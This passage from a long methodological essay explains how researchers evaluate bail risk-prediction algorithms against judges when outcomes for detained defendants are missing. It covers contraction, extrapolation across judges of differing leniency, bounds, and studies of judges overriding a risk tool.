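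The algorithm used the current charge, the defendant's age, and the defendant's criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. It did not use race or sex, and it lacked defendants' answers from the pretrial interview, which covers matters such as work and housing. It was built from gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its AUC for predicting missed court dates among released defendants was 0.707, compared with 0.646 for the PSA in Kentucky.

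### High-risk people whom judges released

Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% had a new arrest. These are observed outcomes, so they don't depend on any assumption about detained defendants. If judges released these defendants because something in the courtroom reassured them, it usually misled them.

Kleinberg and colleagues report that judges were most likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and more likely to detain low-risk people whose charge was serious. The researchers treat this as a mistake in prediction. But a judge could believe that a shoplifter will probably miss court and still think jail too harsh for shoplifting, and the outcome data can't distinguish that judge from one who misjudged the risk.

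Among released defendants, being in the top 1% has a likelihood ratio of about 7 for missing court, above the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen gives for current tools. But the released defendants in this group account for only about 2% of all missed court dates, so most of any gain has to come from less extreme cases.

### Why it matters which judge is on duty

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey found that the most severe judge in their study imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that in New York City's bail courts, the release rate of the most lenient fifth of judges was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the least lenient fifth. Ludwig and Mullainathan were also on the 2018 team.

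Quasi-random assignment means that cases reach judges by rota or chance, so different judges see similar defendants. This rules out the possibility that the gap exists only because some judges see more dangerous people. New York's bail judges work shifts, and a person arrested on a Tuesday night sees whoever is on duty. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only with others working in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week.

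The rota assigns defendants to judges without regard to their characteristics, recorded or not. Two judges on the same rota should therefore see the same mix of both X (the record) and U (unrecorded information). Validation on released defendants can't ensure the same similarity between released and detained defendants.

The comparison also requires that a judge affect a defendant's later behavior only through the decision to release or detain. If lenient judges also explained court dates more clearly or ordered more supervision, their released defendants would miss court less often, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that reduction to the algorithm.

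### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction and also applied it to health care and insurance data. The following example shows how it works for two judges who each see 100 similar defendants.

1. The lenient judge releases 90 of the 100, and police later rearrest 18 of them. The strict judge releases 80, and police rearrest 14.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk.
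3. The researcher removes the 10 riskiest, as if the court had detained them too. Suppose 6 of those 10 had a rearrest.
4. The researcher counts rearrests among the 80 who are left, which gives 12, and compares that number with the strict judge's 14.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Detained | 20 | 10 by the judge, 10 by the algorithm |
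| Released | 80 | 80 |
| Rearrests among the released | 14 | 12 |

Both columns detain 20 people, and every outcome in the table is one that somebody observed, because step 3 only turns releases into detentions.

The comparison also reflects anything the strict judge noticed in court. If a defendant's manner or a victim's statement helped that judge pick the right people to detain, there will be fewer rearrests among the 80. The method doesn't require that the strict judge would have detained all ten of the people the lenient judge detained. It compares two totals, so each judge might have released some people the other would have detained.

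The New York study divided judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group detained 6.6 more people per 100 and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had instead chosen that many extra people to detain from the lenient judges' cases, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the stricter judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining 2.8 more people per 100. Across all four stricter groups, the algorithm would have produced a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number of extra detentions, or the same reduction with 48.2% as many.

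The extra people the stricter judges detained came from every part of the algorithm's risk ranking, including the low-risk end, rather than being the next riskiest defendants on the list.

Even so, most of the algorithm's extra detainees would have come to court. If the lenient judges' cases led to missed court dates at about the citywide rate of 11.3 per 100 defendants, the stricter judges' 6.6 extra detentions prevented about 1.1 missed dates, or one for every six people held. The algorithm's extra detentions would have prevented about 2.3, or one for every three. The algorithm would still have been wrong about two people in three, even though missed court dates are four times as common as violent rearrest.

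### The people nobody released

Contraction never tests the algorithm on the ten people in the example whom even the lenient judge detained, because they stay in jail under both policies. The policy that beat the strict judge therefore depended on both the lenient judge and the algorithm. The lenient judge first detained ten people, perhaps using information the algorithm lacked, and the algorithm then selected ten more.

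An algorithm that ranked all 100 defendants by itself might do worse. Suppose it would detain only 6 of the lenient judge's ten, along with 14 of the 90. If 7 of those 14 had been rearrested after the lenient judge released them, there would be 11 rearrests among the other 76 of the 90. The algorithm would also release 4 people the lenient judge detained, who could add 0 to 4 rearrests. Its total would be between 11 and 15, compared with the strict judge's 14.

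Contraction therefore supports extra detentions better than new releases, though it does support some releases. A strict judge who switched to the combined policy would free some people now in jail, and the lenient judge's files contain the outcomes of people like them. But there are no outcome data for releases beyond the rate of the most lenient judges. In New York, that leaves out about 17 of every 100 defendants, most of whom would presumably be central to any argument about danger.

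*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and formalizes the idea by treating the judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects a person's outcome only by changing which decision they get. Under certain conditions, differences between judges determine a classifier's error rate exactly; otherwise, they give the tightest bounds the data allow. Other researchers use the same differences to estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those detained.

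No such method recovers the outcomes of people whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose inferring some of these outcomes from the judges' agreement. If experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, and we believe their consistency reflects knowledge, we can record the outcome they evidently expected and train the algorithm on it. This lets an algorithm learn what judges already know, but it can't show that the judges are right. New York's officials, for example, were mostly wrong about the Baxstrom patients.

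### Filling in the rest

The paper's most quoted results come from a simulation that goes beyond contraction. In it, the algorithm ranks every defendant by risk, including those whom judges detained, and the court releases everyone below a cutoff. The researchers had to impute outcomes for the detained defendants.

They assigned each detained defendant the risk of released defendants with similar records. They trained the algorithm on 40% of the cases in the working data, estimated the missing outcomes from another 40%, and measured results on the remaining 110,938. If they had used one model for both the ranking and the estimates, its errors in ranking people would have reappeared in the outcomes used to check the ranking.

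| | Detained | Missed court dates per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 26.4% | 11.3 |
| Algorithm, same detention rate | 26.4% | 8.5 (24.7% fewer) |
| Algorithm, same number of missed court dates | 15.3% (41.9% fewer) | 11.3 |

The same simulation, run on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, reduced the outcome by 18.8%, or jailing by 24.5%. Those data did not identify the judge, so contraction was impossible and the result depends entirely on the filled-in outcomes.

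Splitting the data guards against one kind of error, but the simulation still assumes that U does not matter. Giving more weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones would probably not have helped, since Steging and Zbiegień found that this weighting barely changed a model's predictions compared with simply leaving out detained defendants.

The claim that courts could detain 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime depends more on this assumption than the 24.7% figure does. Part of the 24.7% gain comes from detaining people whom judges had released, whose outcomes are known, so the filled-in outcomes matter only for the people released in their place. For the 41.9% figure, the algorithm releases far more people than it newly detains, and its detention rate of 15.3% is lower than that of even the most lenient fifth of judges.

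### Whether unrecorded information would overturn the gains

Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much the filled-in outcomes for detained defendants mattered. They multiplied each one's estimated risk by a factor and reran the simulation with larger and larger factors. The gain shrinks as the factor grows, so how much gain to expect depends on how large a factor is believable.

In the invented court, the swap detains the 150 flagged people whom judges released, which prevents 18 violent rearrests, and frees 150 unflagged detainees. If those detainees had the same 1.8% risk as unflagged people at liberty, they would add about 3 violent rearrests. The swap would stop reducing violent rearrests only if their risk reached 12%, nearly seven times as high. The New York juveniles whom judges tried to detain had 2.4 times the violent rearrest rate of juveniles with similar records, so a factor of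 seven would be surprising.

But that swap is between people with very different scores, and the differences in risk are much smaller near the cutoff. In the Kentucky validation, 19.8% of defendants with a missed-court score of 4 missed court, against 13.9% of those with a score of 3. If detained defendants with a score of 3 were about 1.4 times as likely to miss court as released defendants with the same score, detaining people with a score of 4 in their place would gain nothing. A judge who knows slightly more than the record shows could erase the gain from swaps like these, so the simulated total is less secure than the part that comes from swaps between very different scores.

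The team also tested whether judges' extra information helps them. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior. This "predicted judge" gives the typical decision for a given record and leaves out whatever else influenced a particular judge on a particular day. Its decisions were better than those of the real judges, but they should have been worse if the omitted influences were mostly useful knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded influences on judges, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, add more noise than signal.

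This finding is compatible with the evidence from the New York juveniles, whose judges noticed something that a comparison of records missed, because a judge's departures from the record can contain real information about some defendants and a larger amount of noise about the rest. Ludwig and Mullainathan collect evidence of such noise in other courts, including a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. An average result of this kind doesn't show that a judge should ignore a victim's report of a credible threat, because such reports are rare and would hardly affect the average.

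Judges might also care about outcomes the algorithm did not predict, such as violent crime and the racial makeup of the jail. In the simulation, missed court dates fell, and so did every category of crime, including violent crime. When the algorithm ranked defendants without a racial constraint, the Black share of detainees rose slightly, from 57.3% to 59.8%. When the team required equal release rates for all racial groups, that share fell to 48.8% and missed court dates still dropped by 23.0%.

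### How far this answers the dilemma

Pollanen asks why anyone should trust an algorithm on detained people if it can't outperform judges on released ones. Released defendants alone don't allow that comparison, because judges made the same decision about all of them. Contraction makes the comparison possible by testing the algorithm on the lenient judge's releases and comparing its results with the strict judge's decisions. The algorithm did better on this test, so Pollanen's premise does not hold for missed court dates in New York City.

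The finding also weakens the claim that a tool would be redundant. Judges detained some high-risk defendants without the algorithm, but they released about half of the riskiest 1%. They saw most of the same record the algorithm used, and the algorithm's advantage came from weighing those facts better.

Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a more direct test of judges' predictions. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. A researcher compared these predictions with what happened over the next 20 years and found a correlation of about 0.2. If half of the defendants reoffended, that is equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.61, a little below the PSA's. These were sentencing decisions, and most prisoners are released within 20 years, so the problem of missing outcomes for detained defendants, which complicates bail research, was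 probably small here.

The New York result doesn't show that the tools courts actually use, such as the PSA, would also outperform judges. The New York algorithm learned from several hundred thousand local cases and could combine many facts in complicated ways, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts. To show that the PSA would do as well, its defenders would need to run contraction on its own scores, which requires only a court that assigns cases to judges by rotation and has judges who differ in leniency.

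In New York City, 3.7% of released defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so a flag for violence needs a likelihood ratio of 26 to be right half the time. If an algorithm's flags for the riskiest 1% had a likelihood ratio of about 7, as the New York City algorithm's did for missed court, about 22% of them would be right. An algorithm can therefore predict violence better than judges do and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

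An algorithm that predicts well for people whom some judges release may not predict well for people whom all judges detain. Its success makes extrapolation more reasonable for defendants closest to the line, such as those whom only the most lenient judges would free. The farther a court moves beyond them, the more it relies on the assumption that detained defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. The study gives some reason to trust the algorithm for people whom some judges release, but it offers only a simulation for people whom all judges detain.

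### Why the gains may not appear in court

The simulation also assumes that the court does what the algorithm recommends. In real courts a human makes the final decision, which Ludwig and Mullainathan give as one reason why algorithms in criminal justice have often helped less than people expected. A builder has to know how judges will respond to a score as well as how accurate it is. If judges followed the advice to detain and ignored the advice to release, the jail population would grow, and the result would match neither row of the simulation. Other data are needed to learn how judges respond to a tool they have.

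Ludwig and Mullainathan also argue that algorithms are "fragile", meaning that one bad design choice can ruin the result. Builders typically treat the data as complete, although judges know things the data omit and pursue goals that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. Economists have studied both problems for decades, and the 2018 paper shows how much work it takes to deal with them. A vendor who trains a model on released defendants and reports its AUC has done almost none of this work. Regulation gives vendors and the courts that buy from them little reason to do more. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that some tools have turned out to be no more accurate than judges.

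They recommend building better algorithms, because they think an algorithm is easier to fix than a judge. They have a stake in this view, since their paper discusses an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built for New York City with support from a local nonprofit, the Criminal Justice Agency. The New York results are good evidence that better construction helps predict missed court dates, but it may help much less with violence. Pollanen suspects that court records don't contain enough information to identify the few people who will be violent, and building a model more carefully can't supply information the records lack.

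## Estimating the risk of all New York City defendants from differences between judges

Contraction can't evaluate release rates above those of the most lenient judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated how many New York City defendants would have committed misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, if judges had released all of them. They needed this estimate because judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, and part of that gap might reflect a difference in risk. Court files record misconduct only for released defendants. Subtracting that recorded misconduct from the estimate for all defendants gives an estimate for the detained.

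### An imaginary judge who releases everyone

If a judge on the rota released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would show the risk of defendants in general. No judge does this, so Arnold and colleagues estimate that rate from the judges' actual decisions. They plot each judge as a point, with the release rate on the horizontal axis and the misconduct rate among the people that judge released on the vertical axis. They then fit a line through the points and read off its height at a release rate of 100%.

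Suppose four judges see similar defendants and release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them.

| Release rate | Misconduct among the released | Misconduct per 100 defendants | Misconduct among the ten extra people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 7.2 | – |
| 70% | 14% | 9.8 | 26% |
| 80% | 16% | 12.8 | 30% |
| 90% | 18% | 16.2 | 34% |
| 100% (line extended) | 20% | 20.0 | 38% |

The straight line reaches a misconduct rate of 20% if every defendant is released. The judge who releases 70% sees 9.8 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, so the other 10.2 would have come from the 30 people that judge detained. Their risk is 34%, more than twice the 14% among the people released.

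If the line bends upward after the last judge and reaches 22%, the detained would account for 12.2 cases, and their risk would be about 41%. A two-point error in the overall rate changes the estimate for the detained by nearly seven points, because the whole error falls on them and they are only 30% of defendants. For the ten people whom even the most lenient judge detains, the estimated risk rises from 38% to 58%.

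The slope of the line shows how well judges sort defendants by risk. If judges detained people at random, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be the same at every release rate, and detained defendants would be no riskier than released ones. In the example, the line rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. That fits judges who rank defendants by risk, with risk climbing steadily from 0% for the safest to 40% for the riskiest.

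Arnold and colleagues show that the line can stay straight even if judges rank defendants differently and some do so more accurately, as long as this skill is unrelated to leniency. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the right curve is quadratic.

### What has to hold

The method requires judges to have comparable mixes of cases. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Defendants' recorded characteristics barely predicted how lenient their judge was (p = 0.11). As with contraction, judges must also affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. Arnold and colleagues find this reasonable because bail judges make a single decision, and they cite two studies in which the amount of money bail had no separate effect on defendants.

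The trend must also continue from the most lenient judge to a release rate of 100%, and the chart makes that gap look smaller than it is. Several judges appear above 90%, but these rates are adjusted for the courtrooms where the judges worked. A judge charted at 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants while working in courtrooms with unusually risky cases. The adjustment assumes that a courtroom shifts every judge's rate by the same amount.

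The trend is least informative about murder, kidnapping, arson and major drug offenses, for which New York judges nearly always denied bail. These cases are about 0.8% of the sample, too few to move the average much, but they include many of the defendants the public would most want to keep in jail.

### The estimates

Arnold and colleagues tried three curves. The third, called local linear, fits a separate line at each point on the chart and gives the most weight to judges with release rates near that point. The last two columns below come from subtracting the misconduct of released defendants, using counts in their online appendix.

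| Curve | All white defendants | All Black defendants | Detained white defendants | Detained Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 56% | 57% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 48% | 55% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 60% | 69% |

Misconduct rates among released defendants were about 27% for white and 33% for Black defendants, so the detained were riskier on every curve. On the local linear curve, 65% of all detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 30% of those who were released. The other 35%, about 56,500 cases over five years, would have come to court and had no new arrest. Many of the detained were in jail because they had not paid bail, which counts as detention in the study.

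The study uses the local linear curve for its main estimate because it gives the lowest, and so most cautious, figure for discrimination. When the estimated risk of Black defendants is higher, risk can explain more of the gap in release rates. Even on this curve, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the curve also gives the highest estimate of how risky detained Black defendants were, so it is not a cautious choice for estimating the risk of detained defendants.

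The estimate that 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if all were released may well be too high. If a judge released 90 of every 100 Black defendants, the study's own fit implies about 34.9 cases of misconduct. To reach 43.6 at full release, the last ten people would have to produce 8.7 cases, a rate of 87%, whereas the straight line implies 51%. In the 2018 study of New York's judges, the riskiest 1% of released defendants had a 63% rate of new arrests and a 56% rate of missed court dates. Since either event counts as misconduct, 87% is possible, but it is high for a whole tenth of defendants. The estimate is also imprecise. The estimated rate for detained Black defendants is 69%, give or take about 10 points from sampling error alone.

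### Checks on the curve

Arnold and colleagues tested their extrapolation on misconduct predicted from court records, which they could calculate for all defendants, including those detained. They extended the curves using only the released defendants' predictions, then compared the results with the true average predictions for all defendants. The local linear curve's 95% confidence interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants.

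This is a good test of whether the curves account for the recorded facts that judges use. It can't test the effect of U, what judges know beyond the record, because the predictions don't use that information. If judges detain a few people because of threats they heard about in court, the true curve could rise sharply at the end, and the estimated curves would still pass this test.

When the researchers analyzed boroughs separately and let each judge's leniency change over time, their estimates of overall risk ranged from 31% to 37% for white defendants and from 42% to 48% for Black defendants. An overall risk of 48% would imply that about 84% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

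They also fitted a model in which each judge sees a noisy signal of a defendant's risk and releases anyone below a cutoff. The model estimated the risk of white defendants at 39.1%. That is higher than the maximum of 37.7% implied by the results for judges who release 90%, which assumes that every defendant they detained would have committed misconduct. Sampling error could explain the difference, but both numbers depend on fits that are least reliable at the far end of the chart.

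For violence, the same method gives a rate of 1.4% for both white and Black defendants. At that base rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 70 to be right half the time, so Pollanen's conclusion would hold easily. But this estimate deserves little weight. Its 95% confidence interval for Black defendants runs from about 0.2% to 2.6%. Kleinberg and colleagues found that 3.7% of released defendants in New York had a violent rearrest in the same years. Those rearrests alone would be about 2.7% of all defendants, more than the estimated 1.4%. Either the two studies define a violent rearrest differently or the extrapolation is too low.

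### Testing and correcting an algorithm

The same approach can measure an algorithm's accuracy for all defendants, including those detained. In their 2021 paper on algorithms, Arnold and colleagues trained boosted trees on released defendants, as Kleinberg's team had, and had the algorithm recommend release for the 73% with the lowest predicted risk. For each judge, they calculated the share of released defendants who both had a release recommendation and committed misconduct. They again extended the trend across judges to full release, to estimate this share among all defendants.

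Their estimates imply that about 64% of the defendants the algorithm would detain would have committed misconduct, compared with 30% of those it would release. The flag's likelihood ratio is about 2.8. This ratio covers both detained and released defendants, whereas ratios from ordinary validation cover only released ones. It counts misconduct of any kind, and the doubts about the local linear curve also apply to it. Subtracting the released defendants would give the flag's accuracy among detained defendants alone, which Pollanen's dilemma depends on.

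Arnold and colleagues also measured racial discrimination in the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, so they concluded that selective labels caused little bias. That finding is about the gap between two groups, and errors in the two groups' estimates can partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

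The missing outcomes mattered more for accuracy. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) corrected a simpler algorithm, a linear regression on 12 facts about a defendant's record and charges. A regression can be computed from averages alone, such as the average outcome and the average of each input multiplied by the outcome, so they did not have to guess any individual's missing outcome. They extrapolated each average to full release, as before, and computed the regression from the results.

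The correction reduced the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for misconduct, 0 for none), by about 12.5% from 0.24. If overall risk was about 39%, as the 2022 estimates imply, assigning every defendant that probability would also have given an error of 0.24. By this measure, the uncorrected algorithm, trained on released defendants, was therefore hardly better than assigning everyone the average risk. A further adjustment removed the racial gap in scores with little loss of accuracy.

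There are two reasons for caution about the 12.5%. The researchers measured the error with the same extrapolated averages they used to build the corrected model, so the corrected model was bound to do at least as well. If the extrapolation is wrong, the size of the gain is wrong too. The gain could also come largely from raising all the scores because they were generally too low. That would be a form of recalibration, which does not change the likelihood ratio.

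### Marginal defendants

A marginal defendant is one whom some judges would release and others would detain. In the example, moving from the judge who releases 60% to the one who releases 90% adds 30 releases and 9 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. These 30 marginal defendants therefore have a risk of 9 divided by 30, or 30%. This calculation needs no extrapolation, because judges released defendants like these and courts recorded any misconduct.

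This method usually also depends on the assumption that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If each releases some people the other would detain, the 30% combines several groups of defendants. In New York, a statistical test rejected the assumption clearly for Black defendants and less strongly for white defendants.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used randomly assigned judges in this way in 2018 to study how pretrial detention affects defendants. Arnold and colleagues use one of that study's results to calculate that releasing 2,609 more New York defendants a year would recover about $78 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 per person. The result that Pollanen cites is a rise in violent crime of about half a percentage point, or one more case for every 200 marginal defendants released.

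Half a point is surprisingly low. Detained defendants can't commit crimes outside, so if the figure covered only the period before trial, it would equal the marginal defendants' own risk of violence. They would then be less likely to commit violence than the average released defendant, whose risk Pollanen puts at 2% to 5%. The figure may use a narrower definition of violence, or cover a longer period in which detention leads to some later crime. In either case, it isn't comparable to his 3% base rate.

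Even a perfect estimate for marginal defendants would leave out the people whom every judge detains. In the example, the marginal defendants' rate is 30% whether none or all of the ten people whom every judge detains would commit misconduct, but the overall rate would be 16.2% if none would and 26.2% if all would.

The New York extrapolation covers even the people whom every judge detains, if one accepts its curve. It suggests that including all detained defendants raises the misconduct rate moderately, from 30% to 39%. If violence rose in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, a 3% base rate would become 4%, and a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 24 instead of 32 to be right half the time.

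### Accepting only a range

Some researchers report bounds instead of fitting a curve. In their view, the data stop at the most lenient judges' release rate, so any single estimate beyond it depends on the analyst's choice of curve. Arnold and colleagues calculated bounds too. They put the overall risk of Black defendants between 28.0% and 48.0% using judges who release 80%, and between 34.9% and 44.9% using judges who release 90%.

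Based on the judges who release 90% of defendants, the risk among people in jail is between 31% and 73% for white defendants and between 40% and 73% for Black defendants. Even the lowest values are above the risk among released defendants, which is 27% for white defendants and 33% for Black defendants. New York's judges therefore detained riskier people on average, and this conclusion requires no assumption about the tenth of defendants whom the 90% judges don't release. The ranges are too wide to show whether detained defendants were slightly riskier than released defendants or more than twice as risky.

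When a court has no usable differences between judges, an analyst can instead limit how different the hidden outcomes may be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with a number Γ (gamma). Among people with the same record, the odds of the outcome for hidden cases can be at most Γ times the odds for observed cases, and at least 1/Γ times. If the observed probability is p, the hidden one lies between

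p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

Most validation studies assume that Γ is 1, meaning that people with the same record have the same risk whether or not their outcomes are observed. Mansouri uses the limit to bound a model's average error in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%, because the largest errors may be among the missing outcomes. The limit can also bound a PPV. In the invented court, judges released 150 flagged defendants, 12% of whom had a violent rearrest, and detained another 150.

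| Γ | Risk of flagged defendants in jail | PPV of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% to 21% | 9% to 17% |
| 3 | 4% to 29% | 8% to 21% |
| 5 | 3% to 41% | 7% to 26% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 6% to 56% |

For the flag to be right half the time, Γ would have to be at least 54. Among the New York juveniles matched on their records, the odds of a violent rearrest were 2.7 times as high for those whom judges had tried to detain. Even if that ratio were several times larger for adult defendants, the flag would still usually be wrong. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the detained defendants' true risk, but it applies to a court where violent rearrest is rare and judges detain half of the flagged people. It would be weaker in a court that detained nearly all of them.

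Researchers can't estimate Γ from the data, so they have to get it from expert knowledge or from cases where someone observed the hidden outcomes. The method also fails for any kind of defendant whom judges never release. Within those limits, a model passes a safety threshold if the worst value in its range does, and one model beats another if their ranges don't overlap. If the ranges do overlap, the method can't determine which model is better, and more records of the same kind won't help, because they reduce sampling error but not the rest of the range's width.

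Mansouri illustrates this with one model that always predicts "no" and another that always predicts "yes". Suppose the outcomes of a quarter of the population are visible, and half of them are "yes". Each model is wrong on half of the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is "yes", the figures are reversed, even though the visible records are the same.

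A range can still settle some practical questions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a court or lender could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair. They place no limit on the hidden outcomes, but they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' decision rates are. For some algorithms, a better alternative exists whatever the hidden outcomes are, and the researchers can then construct a single replacement that is better in every case. To find the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they have to assume that people with the same record have the same risk whether or not anyone observed their outcomes.

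Otherwise, the way to narrow a range is to find out some of the hidden outcomes. Mansouri finds that the most useful to reveal are those whose probability is most uncertain and which would change the model's measured error the most. In a test on loans whose repayment was known but deliberately hidden, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. A lender may be able to find out how a rejected applicant repaid a loan from another lender, but a court would have to release a sample of the people it now detains.

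## Judges who override a risk tool

The judges in the New York studies never saw the predictions that researchers later compared with their decisions. In a court that uses a risk tool, the judge sees the score before deciding and may override the tool's recommendation. These overrides should improve on the recommendations if judges know something useful that the tool lacks, and should do worse if judges fail to use information the tool contains.

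*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in a big city in the mid-Atlantic region, which adopted a pretrial risk tool earlier than most of the United States.

### How the court used its tool

The city's tool resembles the PSA. It adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into a 1-to-6 score for missing court and another for a new arrest. In this court, a flag is a recommendation to detain, which the tool makes when a defendant scores 6 for a new arrest. The tool flagged 5,863 defendants and recommended release, sometimes with check-ins, for the other 31,992.

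By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again ("misconduct" in the study). They may not release a likely absconder because jail seems too harsh for shoplifting, as a New York judge might have done, so one difficulty with the New York data does not arise here.

The judges also usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing is by video and generally lasts less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attends. The report describes the charges and the defendant's address, and a pretrial officer can note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim. The tool uses none of this information, but the researchers could code it, so they could observe much of U, the information that judges have and the tool lacks.

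Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and 54% of flagged defendants went free.

That second figure is hard to interpret because the study counts an override by whether the defendant got out. Of the flagged defendants who got out, 82% had to pay money bail. Some judges may have set an amount they expected would keep the person in jail, but a relative found the money. The results therefore reflect both judges' decisions and the bail system.

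### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so a simple comparison would reward strictness. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with what the tool would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. For judge j the measure is

Δ = (misconduct rate among the people judge j released) − (misconduct rate if the court had released the same share of defendants, lowest scores first)

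A judge who overrides the tool only to release more or fewer people, and otherwise follows its ranking, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the tool did.

The second term includes people whom the tool would release but judges detained. To estimate it, the researchers used the method that Arnold and colleagues had used in New York, which extends the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. They applied it only to defendants at or below a given score, and repeated this for a range of scores.

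Much less extrapolation is needed here. At the lower scores, at least one judge generally released everyone, so the data nearly show what happens when all of those defendants are released. The tool would also detain the highest scorers, so the comparison doesn't depend on guessing how they would have behaved. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, and assumed the best and worst about the defendants beyond it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 87% and 90%. Without using the differences between judges, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

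### What the overrides achieved

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rates, or about 300 extra cases a year. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random.

| Outcome counted | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
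|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Any misconduct, ignoring when each judge worked | 97% | 41% |

The results in the first column are robust, but those in the second are not, because their standard errors are 12 to 16 points and the estimate falls to 20% when only missed court dates count. The claim that most judges ranked defendants worse than a simple points table is therefore safer than the claim that most did worse than chance.

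These judges also seem to have detained people who were no riskier than the ones they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The extended line gives a rate of 14.7% if the court had released everyone, which implies only about 9% for the 6,505 people it detained. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7% changes the estimate for the detained by about six points. But even the top of its 95% interval is about 20%, so on this estimate the detained were not "vastly more dangerous", contrary to Pollanen's first possibility.

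Judges did better in New York, where the main estimate was that 65% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 30% of defendants who were released. Courts evidently differ, so results from one city can't show how dangerous detained defendants are in general.

Among people whom judges released after reading this court's risk scores, 29% of those flagged and 14% of the others committed misconduct, so the scores added information beyond the judges' decisions. The tool also outperformed the judges. The earlier New York result had left open whether the simpler tools that courts actually use could do this. A boosted-tree algorithm like the New York one would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points.

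The tool influenced the judges' decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But a judge can follow a recommendation without learning anything about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, which could happen if judges expect less blame for a bad outcome when they followed the recommendation.

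### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges outperformed the tool. To study them, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. They classed a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, which is a looser standard than outperforming it. The high-skill judges decided about a fifth of the cases, and misconduct rates under them were on average 1.5 points below the tool's. Rates under the low-skill judges were 3.5 points above the tool's.

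The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at the same scores. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but the study tested many characteristics, and this difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that included all of them.

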